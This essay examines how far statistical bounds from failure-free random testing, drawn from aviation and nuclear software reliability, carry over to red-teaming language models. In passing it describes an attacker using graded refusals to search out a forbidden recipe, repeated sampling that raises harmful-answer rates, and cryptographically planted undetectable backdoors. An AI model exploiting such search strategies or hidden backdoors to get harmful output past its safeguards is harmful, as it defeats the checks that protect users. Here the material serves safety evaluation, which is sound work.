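# Statistical bounds on failure rates from random testing, and whether they apply to optimisation-based search

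## Rare failures, absent failures and failures an attacker can find

Random testing estimates how often a program fails. A tester runs the program on randomly drawn inputs and counts the failures. Even if there are none, the tester can use the number of tests to calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, and more tests without a failure lower that limit. Engineers have used this method on aircraft and nuclear software, where simulators can reproduce the conditions of use fairly well.

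Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use a different kind of test called red-teaming. People or other programs try to make the model misbehave, and they use what they learn from one attempt to plan the next. Sometimes they find no failures, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-teaming regularly misses failures before a model's release. This is a practical reason to be careful about treating a million attempts without a failure as statistical evidence that the failure is very rare or absent.

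### Prompts, failures and judges

Suppose a chatbot must never tell anyone how to make a certain poison gas. Let X be the set of all prompts anyone could send it, and F the set of prompts that make it give the recipe. A failure is an output that breaks the stated requirement on one input, so the chatbot fails once each time it gives the recipe.

Software engineers have used roughly this picture for decades. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) say a failure happens when a run's outputs do not meet the requirements, and a fault is whatever someone must change in the program to stop the failure happening again. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) describe a fault as a subset of the input space on which the program fails. A language model usually has no faulty line of code, so it is more useful to talk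 about a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs on which the system fails in the same way or from the same cause. Our chatbot might reveal the recipe whenever the request is written as a scene from a play, and also whenever it is in a little-used language. Those are two failure modes, and F contains both groups of prompts.

Musa and Ackerman point out that any but the most trivial program has orders of magnitude more possible inputs than anyone could test, and that a single bit out of thousands may separate an input that works from one that doesn't. Testers therefore have to sample inputs from X and choose which distribution to use. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. For a chatbot, these are mostly harmless requests about homework, emails and recipes. The test distribution is the one the test inputs are drawn from, and it can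 be quite different, for example only questions about poison gas.

For any distribution D, the failure rate is the probability that one input drawn from D causes a failure:

D(F) = Σ D(x), summed over every prompt x in F.

A system has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on D, the distribution of inputs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, warns that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same chatbot could fail on one prompt in ten million from ordinary users and on one in fifty from a forum devoted to breaking chatbots.

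Testing also needs a judge to decide which answers count as failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, name three kinds: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier and a human moderator. Any failure the judge can't recognise is left out of the measured failure rate. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, argues that a statistical guarantee for ordinary software likewise covers only the kinds of failure that the test generator can produce and the checking tool can recognise. If our judge looks for the name of one ingredient, and the chatbot describes the ingredient without naming it, the tester will record a pass.

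### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the chatbot's developer announces that the model "does not give out the recipe". This could mean any of three things.

1. The rarity claim: D(F) is below some number, say one in a million.
2. The absence claim: F is empty, so no prompt at all gets the recipe.
3. The resistance claim: no attacker with a given budget can find a member of F.

The rarity claim can be true even when the absence claim is false. Suppose X contains exactly 10¹² prompts, each a string of twelve digits, and users pick among them uniformly at random. The chatbot gives the recipe in response to one string and refuses all the others. D(F) is then 10⁻¹², a million times smaller than the rarity claim requires, but the absence claim is false because F contains that one string. A tester who draws a million prompts at random has about one chance in a million of hitting it. A service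 that handled a billion such prompts a day would go about a thousand days, on average, between failures.

If every wrong string gets the same flat refusal, the attacker can do no better than try the strings one at a time, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average. If the refusal instead gets slightly less firm with each correctly placed digit, the attacker can find the first digit in at most ten tries, then the second, and will have the recipe within 120. The resistance claim then fails against anyone who can send 120 prompts, even though F and D(F) are unchanged. The failure rate doesn't measure whether failed attempts give any hint of the way to F, which is what the attacker most wants to know.

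The digits are artificial, but real software does contain very rare faults. Littlewood reproduces an analysis of problem reports for large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Software with many such faults can still easily satisfy the rarity claim.

The absence claim implies the other two, because an empty F has probability zero under every distribution and contains nothing for an attacker to find. Neither of the other two implies absence. Even D(F) = 0 does not show that F is empty, since F may consist entirely of prompts to which D gives no probability, such as requests in a language the tester never used.

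Less obviously, the resistance claim can be true while the absence claim is false. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. A dishonest firm can use digital signatures, the cryptographic tool for proving that a message is genuine, to build in a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can then get whatever decision they like by changing any application very slightly. For anyone without the key who can only submit applications and see the decisions, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored program differs from the honest one. Failing inputs therefore lie close to every ordinary application, but no realistic search of that kind will find one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions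 and concerns a backdoor planted deliberately in a classifier, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces anything similar. It does show that, in general, we can't conclude that a program has no failures because nobody could find one.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe that a tester who sees only a system's inputs and outputs may need a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples to prove that it has no failures. Formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning about a system's internals, can sometimes prove this, but they judge large neural networks generally too big for it.

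### What an attacker's budget contains

The resistance claim means little without a stated budget for the attacker. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security against effort, instead of the running time used in reliability engineering. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so running time is a poor measure of security. Effort covers money, time, skill and experience, including practice on other systems. For a chatbot, the budget would specify how many prompts the attacker may send, how much computing power they have, and whether they can inspect the model's internals or only read its answers.

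Littlewood and colleagues also noticed that an attacker gains from failed attempts. Someone who tries passwords without repeating any has a shorter list after every wrong guess, and could sell that knowledge to another attacker. More generally, attackers learn, drop lines of attack that seem exhausted and invent ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. They concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers are used to. This is a difficulty for the rarity claim, because D(F) is defined only for a given D, and here D changes as the attacker works.

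They did not think this made probability useless, though. To the owner, an input invented by an attacker looks much like an unexpected natural one, because the owner had thought of neither. They left the question to empirical work.

### Drawing at random and searching

In random testing, the tester fixes D in advance and draws each input from it independently, regardless of earlier results. The share of tests that fail is then an estimate of D(F), and if none fail, a simple formula gives an upper limit on D(F). Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly every test passes.

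Optimisation-based search uses earlier results to steer later inputs towards failure. It needs a score for how close each input came to causing a failure. Corso and colleagues give the example of collision avoidance, where the score can be the distance by which two vehicles missed each other. For the chatbot, it might be how firmly it refuses, as with the twelve digits. Fuzzing, which tests ordinary software with many machine-generated inputs, can be either random or optimisation-based.

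The two methods suit different jobs. Corso and colleagues separate falsification, which means finding at least one failure, from estimating the probability of failure. A search that is good at falsification can be worthless for estimating that probability if one simply counts the failures it finds. *CART* (2026) reports that, for language models, searching onward from a set of fixed benchmark cases usually gave a higher failure rate than replaying the cases unchanged. The models were no worse during the search, but the search had moved the prompts closer to F. Its failure rate therefore applies only to the prompts it selected and can't be used as the rate among users.

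### Chance enters twice in a language model

Ordinary software is mostly deterministic, but Littlewood explains why engineers still need probability. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Chance enters only through the choice of input, because nobody knows when such an input will next occur in use.

A language model's output is also random. The model writes its answer a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes for the possible next pieces. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and the unwanted behaviour on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a fixed prompt x produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, written here as p(x). The failure rate is then the average of p(x) over prompts drawn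 from D, Σ D(x) p(x), which reduces to D(F) when every p(x) is 0 or 1.

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Two chatbots can both fail one time in a thousand, even if one always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, while the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on every prompt. A tester who asks each prompt once can't tell them apart, but an attacker can. The attacker has to find a prompt that makes the first chatbot fail, but can use any prompt on the second, and repeating it a thousand times gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

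Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variance with a standard identity. Total variance equals the variance between questions plus the average variance between answers to the same question. All of the variance lies between questions for the first chatbot and between answers for the second. Asking the same questions many times averages away the noise in the answers, but it does not reduce the error from testing only a sample of the possible questions.

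Repeating a request can reveal failures that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five fairly small open models. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

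These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was a trained model. If a judge randomly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer among 10,000, even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure is far below 63%, which suggests that the judge doesn't raise false alarms at that rate for every model. Still, measuring rarer failures requires a more accurate judge.

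Random answers also make it less clear what an empty F would mean. Nazeri and colleagues remark that the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero, so if F contains every prompt with p(x) above zero, it may contain nearly every prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for the possibility that a share π of requests never succeed, for instance because of a safety filter. An attacker who repeats every request without limit then succeeds on a fraction 1 − π of them.

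A more useful absence claim therefore includes a threshold, for example, that no prompt has an elicitation probability above one in a million. F is then the set of prompts above that threshold. Such a claim could matter to someone and might be refutable, but even if it is true, the recipe could still come out. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

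Suppose a tester reports a clean result for the chatbot, meaning that a set of tests or a search found no failure. If the prompts were a random sample, the natural claim to examine is that failures are rare, and the mathematics for that is old. The case is harder if an attacker or an optimiser chose the prompts. Can a search that found nothing put any number on D(F)? Can it support the claim that a whole failure mode is absent, or only that this searcher, with this budget, didn't reach it? What would one have to know about the search before believing either?

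## Upper bounds from random tests that find no failure

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from D, sends each one to the chatbot once, and never gets the recipe. Let p be the chatbot's failure rate under D. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would take a lot of luck. The tester chooses how much luck is too much to believe in, usually 5%, calls that number α, and solves

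(1 − p)ⁿ = α

for p. The answer, p = 1 − α^(1/n), is the upper confidence bound. With any higher failure rate, the tester would have seen a clean result less than 5% of the time.

Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p). Rounded up, this is the number of failure-free tests needed to establish a chosen bound p.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence |
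|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. In smaller samples the rule slightly overestimates the bound: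 for ten patients it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

However large n gets, 3/n stays above zero, so a clean random sample can support the claim that failures are rare but never the claim that there are none. For the chatbot with a single failing twelve-digit string, a million clean tests give an upper bound of three in a million, which is correct but three million times the real rate.

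### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular chatbot's failure rate lies below the bound. Suppose the true rate is just over one in 1,000, and twenty testers each draw 2,995 prompts. On average, about one of them will see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000, with no way to detect the error from the data.

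The number of attempts therefore matters. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, which had to be shown to have a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. They point out that any system, whatever its true failure rate, will eventually pass a test of 4,603 demands if the test is repeated enough times. A system with a failure probability of exactly one in 1,000 passes about one time in a hundred.

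They also warn against assuming that 99% is practically certain and so treating the bound as the failure rate. If there is a 1% chance that the rate is above one in 1,000, it could be anywhere between there and 1, and the bound doesn't show where. It is just as easy to overestimate the rate by treating the bound as an estimate, since the rate that best fits a result with no failures is zero.

Two testers with identical failure-free results can report different 95% upper bounds, depending on which interval their statistics software calculates. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the upper end is really a 97.5% limit. That limit is about 3.7/n, almost a quarter higher than the one-sided 95% limit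 of about 3/n.

### When some tests fail

One failure doesn't make the sample useless. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to r failures in n tests. The upper bound is the value of p at which r or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k from 0 to r.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. When r = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation we started from. For 10,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0 in 10,000 after no failures, 4.7 in 10,000 after one and 10.5 in 10,000 after five.

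Littlewood and Wright's reactor software could meet its target of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence with one failure in 6,636 demands, or with nine in 18,779. In practice no regulator would license it with a known fault, so engineers would repair the fault and test again. The obvious rule is to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the tests that the program passed before it failed. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, their calculation requires about 5,600 further demands without failure, a thousand more than the original test, because an early failure is evidence of a poor program.

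That calculation makes no allowance for any improvement from the repair. They defend this on the grounds that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the failure rate, which may have been very little. They also concede that their method isn't cautious enough about bad repairs, which could make the program worse by any amount.

### Starting from a belief about the failure rate

Most people who read "95% confidence" want the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. A tester can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but must first say how plausible each failure rate was before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives formulas of this kind for software. The formulas allow for some inputs being more likely than others, and the tester can adjust the estimate when assumptions about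 the inputs change.

The usual choice for the starting belief is a beta distribution, which gives a failure rate p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. One can think of a and b roughly as numbers of failures and passes that the tester imagines having seen already. The arithmetic is then very simple. After n clean tests, b becomes b + n and a stays as it was, so the average of the updated belief is

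a / (a + b + n).

With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing. After n clean tests, the posterior mean failure rate is 1/(n + 2), and the 95% upper bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.05. This is the earlier equation with n + 1 in place of n, so 2,994 clean tests now give the bound that previously required 2,995.

The agreement depends on the choice of a and b. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting beliefs, all meant to express ignorance, can give conflicting answers when no failure has been seen. After 2,995 clean tests, another standard choice, a = b = ½, gives an average of about one in 6,000 instead of one in 3,000, and lowers the 95% limit from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,600. A factor of two matters little when the limit is a thousand times higher than the required failure rate, but it matters more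 when the two are close.

The same paper argues that testers should be candid rather than conservative, because a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise objects that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine several bounds. Suppose a service fails if any of its ten programs fails, and each program has passed 3,000 independent tests. Adding the ten bounds of one in 1,000 gives one in 100. But if the ten failure rates added up to one in 1,000, all 30,000 tests would pass only about 5% of the time. The correct 95% bound for the service is therefore about one in 1,000, a tenth of the sum.

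### Failures per hour

Software that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight control, has no natural unit like a prompt. Engineers give its failure rate per hour instead, written λ. If λ is constant, the program survives t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives

t = −ln α / λ,

or about 3/λ at 95% confidence. To show a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months.

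For civil aircraft, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. To demonstrate this, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 34 years, if the tester could afford that many copies and enough simulated flying to test them all.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the requirement of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They don't think this is too much to ask of a single system, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

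### Butler and Finelli's argument

Life-critical systems are usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software meets this requirement.

A system that just meets the strictest version, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, has an average time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy until it fails would wait 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Even then, one failure is very little data. A test that stops at the first failure, and wrongly rejects a good system only 5% of the time, would accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Reducing the chance of accepting the worse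 system to about 2% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies.

These figures come from treating the program as a black box. Engineers had hoped to improve on them by using more information, and Butler and Finelli considered two ways of doing so.

One was the reliability growth model. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and carry on, and the model extrapolates from the improvement so far to the current failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A line fitted to the logarithms of the data reaches that level after 23 repairs, but by then faults are so rare that the 23rd alone would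 take about 340,000 years to appear. The match with the figure for 10⁻⁹ per hour is a coincidence. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the fitted lines stay straight far beyond any data.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability growth slows down because testers find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In one command and control system they describe, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to its next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had occurred.

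The other hope was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version is wrong independently on one input in a million, at least two are wrong together on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the system's probability of failing within an hour is about 10⁻⁸, and the amount of testing each version needs is feasible.

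This result depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the same versions could have a failure probability for the hour anywhere between zero and about one in 100. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than expected under independence.

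Measuring how often versions fail together, and using that rate to estimate the system's reliability, runs into the same problem as testing the whole system. Following an argument by Douglas Miller in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli show that no two versions can fail together more often than the whole system fails. To show that the system is good enough, testers would therefore have to show that these joint failures are as rare as system failures must be. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would then rate the system several hundred times safer than it is.

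Experiments can therefore refute independence in fairly unreliable programs but can't confirm it in very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw, which were to relax the requirement or to give up on measuring whether software meets it.

The argument about versions applies to chatbots too, since language models can also share blind spots. The very long test times carry over less well. Butler and Finelli noticed that those times shrink if a system handles few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, their 1.14 million years for ten inputs a second becomes 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day. They set this case aside because real-time control systems don't work like that. But a chatbot's failure rate is per query, and its developer can run thousands of queries at once, so three million tests without a failure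 are well within reach. The difficulty is the number of queries the chatbot will receive once people use it.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli from the Bayesian side. They asked what someone who knows nothing else should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If every value of λ starts out equally plausible, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is

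t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in eleven of running another 10,000. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the first failure, one would have to observe 10⁹ hours without a failure.

The figure of one half is consistent with the 95% bound from the same data. The bound rules out failure rates above 3/t₀, but at exactly that rate the program would survive another t₀ hours only 5% of the time, so the bound alone gives very little assurance. The figure of one half comes from averaging over all the possible rates, most of which are lower.

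Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating every failure rate as equally plausible is a strange way to represent ignorance, because it takes absurdly high rates as seriously as low ones. They chose it partly because a more natural-looking candidate gives probabilities that don't add up to one when there are no failures. So they also tried observers with real prior beliefs. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure, and the program has run for 1,000 hours without one. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the program passes had already given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another, 49.9%. The test moved the first observer by four percentage points and the second by almost nothing.

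Strong confidence in such a system must therefore come mostly from sources other than the test. The development method's track record is one possible source, but if we start from similar ignorance about the method, ten successes in ten projects imply only an 11 in 12 chance of success on the next. Combining this record with a long failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. A different kind of prior belief, that the program may contain no faults at all, can help more.

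The aviation software standard set no numerical targets, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy numbers, and offered guidance on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of the assurance needed. They preferred the approach of Britain's nuclear industry, whose guidelines said that nobody should assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Designers then have to add separate safety systems so that the plant doesn't depend on the software being more reliable than that.

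About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Some requirements had become even harder to verify. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B power station two decades earlier. People had often misread them as saying that testing can't establish anything better than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but they pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

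Computers had become so fast and cheap that engineers could simulate far more tests than before. In their view, this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted.

### A billion queries

If a chatbot fails on a fraction p of queries, a billion queries will produce 10⁹ × p failures on average. After 2,995 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is one in 1,000, so the developer can't rule out a million failures. After 2,995,731 clean tests, the bound is one in a million, and the developer still can't rule out a thousand failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure takes about three billion clean tests.

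An upper bound on the failure rate that looks excellent to a single user can look poor to a company that handles billions of messages. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, and they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) shows that the number of users has grown since. At the 2025 rate, users send a billion messages in less than ten hours, and a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day. Someone who sends ten messages a day would meet one of these failures about once in 270 years.

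These are upper limits, and the real number of failures could be far lower. If every failure rate is treated as equally plausible before testing, the Bayesian average after three million clean tests is about 330 failures per billion queries. On the same assumption, the chance that the next billion queries pass without any failure is about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need 19 billion clean tests. Using confidence bounds instead, the developer would need about 58 billion clean tests to be 95% confident that the chance is at least 95%.

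A large developer could conceivably run three billion tests, since its users send that many messages in little more than a day. But even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to read them all before anyone could say the tests had found no failures.

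## The assumptions behind the bounds, and what breaks when they fail

The bound 3/n assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the inputs users will send. It also assumes that the judge notices every failure, the system doesn't change, the tester reports all the results, and the system behaves the same under test as in use. Engineers debated most of these conditions long before chatbots existed, because an international standard lets them apply the same mathematics to software that has already run for years.

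### Failure-free hours as evidence

IEC 61508 is a general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable equipment. Its non-binding Annex D describes how to use existing software's history as evidence of its reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table. At 95% confidence, the least demanding of the four safety levels requires three million hours without a failure, and the most demanding requires three billion. These figures are 3/λ, where λ is the lowest hourly failure rate in each level's range.

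Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the standard's conditions for equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The tests must be independent of each other and have the same distribution as real demands. An "adequate mechanism" must detect failures, and there must be more than 100 tests, none of which fails.

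Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report hearing from safety assessors that many developers ignore the conditions and just plug numbers into the formula. They describe a company that wants to run critical equipment on an existing operating system. Logs from many copies of the system show a total of about 10⁸ hours (11,400 years) without a failure of the function the company needs. By the formula, this is more than enough, but Ladkin and Littlewood say the approach generally won't work.

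Ladkin and Littlewood's main objection is that an operating system keeps state, so its response to an input can depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on. One independent draw is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including the timing of every input. Such runs hardly ever repeat, and the company would have to show that future runs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones. They couldn't see how anyone would do this. Even restarting the computer may not fully reset its state, since Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers.

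Logs can also fail to show that a program depends on some condition, if that condition held the whole time. In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals, and had tried to make sure of it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor want to abandon these statistics for most software. One of their examples is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. This is a good argument against applying the formulas mechanically, but a weaker one against the mathematics, because those hours were not a random sample of dates.

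*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that doubt about the assumptions should lower an assessor's confidence in the result. Suppose 4,603 clean tests give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but the assessor sees a 10% chance that some assumption is so wrong that the tests are worthless. The assessor's confidence is then about 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, and more clean tests can't raise it above 90%.

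### Tests that match use

Let P be the operational profile, Q the test distribution and F the set of inputs that cause failures. Random tests from Q give a bound on Q(F), but the failure rate in use is P(F). Unless something links P to Q, passing every test puts no bound on P(F).

To prove this, suppose the tester tried the prompts x₁ to xₙ and all of them passed. Let y be a prompt the tester didn't try, and suppose the chatbot fails only on y. For any v between 0 and 1, suppose users send y with probability v and x₁ the rest of the time. Then P(F) = v. The test results are the same for every v, so they can't rule out any failure rate from 0 to 1, however large n is.

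A limit on the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) provides a link. This ratio is how many times more likely a prompt is in use than in testing. If it never exceeds M, then P(x) ≤ M·Q(x) for every prompt, and adding up over the prompts in F gives

P(F) = Σ P(x) ≤ Σ M·Q(x) = M·Q(F).

If M = 100 and Q(F) ≤ 10⁻⁴, then P(F) ≤ 10⁻². Showing that Q(F) ≤ 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, from which the tester can conclude only that users see a failure on at most 1 in 100 prompts. If the tests were drawn from P itself, 299 failure-free tests would support the same conclusion. The tester can't tighten the inequality without knowing more about F, because every failing prompt might be exactly 100 times more common in use than in the tests.

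The inequality is even less useful against an attacker. Someone who has found a failing prompt x can send it every time, which makes P(x) = 1 and M at least 1/Q(x). For the chatbot that fails on one of 10¹² equally likely strings, M = 10¹² and Q(F) = 10⁻¹². The inequality then gives P(F) ≤ 1, which is true of any system.

Nobody knows the probability of each prompt, so testers group inputs into classes and divide each class's share in use by its share in testing. Bishop and Povyakalo show that the bound grows by at most the largest of these ratios, provided the tests within each class are typical of that class. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If each class is as common in use as in testing, the 95% bound is about one in 1,000. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the ratio is 51 and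 the bound rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39% within that class.

Only 300 more tests of the rare class are needed to bring the worst case down to 2.2 in 1,000, if no class's share of demands rises by more than ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes restores the original bound.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) suggests that a tester who can't decide between several possible profiles can use all of them. With five candidates and a fifth of the tests drawn from each, Q(x) is at least P(x)/5 whichever candidate is right, so M is at most 5. For ordinary software, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses how often each segment of the code runs to derive, in some cases, a single bound for every possible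 profile. It isn't clear what would replace code segments in a language model. Chatbot developers can still replay real conversations, or deliberately sample from a different distribution and reweight the results.

Ladkin and Littlewood say that the two distributions must be identical. They give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of its logs as irrelevant, so Q gives that combination a probability of zero and M is infinite. If the buyer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the program will occasionally fail, although the two profiles differ at only one point. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also rejects relaxing the conditions slightly in return for slightly less confidence,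 because software can behave quite differently on nearly identical inputs.

This seems too strict when the target is modest. If a share δ of real inputs lies outside what the tests could have produced, those inputs add at most δ to the failure rate, even if they all fail. A maintenance combination that turns up once in a million inputs hardly affects a claim of one failure in 1,000, as long as the program recovers afterwards. It would invalidate a claim of one in a billion, which is closer to what the standard's highest levels require.

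### Tests that repeat one another

Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random and words each one ten ways, making 3,000 prompts. If all 3,000 pass, the formula for independent tests bounds the failure rate at one in 1,000. But a chatbot that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others too, so the nine extra wordings of each request provide less evidence than nine new requests would.

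Survey statisticians deal with this by using the correlation ρ between results in the same group. If each of m results has variance σ², their sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs and each contributes ρσ². This is larger than the variance for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

called the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective number of tests. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 3,000 prompts count as about 545 and the bound rises to about one in 180. With ρ = 1 they count as 300, and the bound is one in 100.

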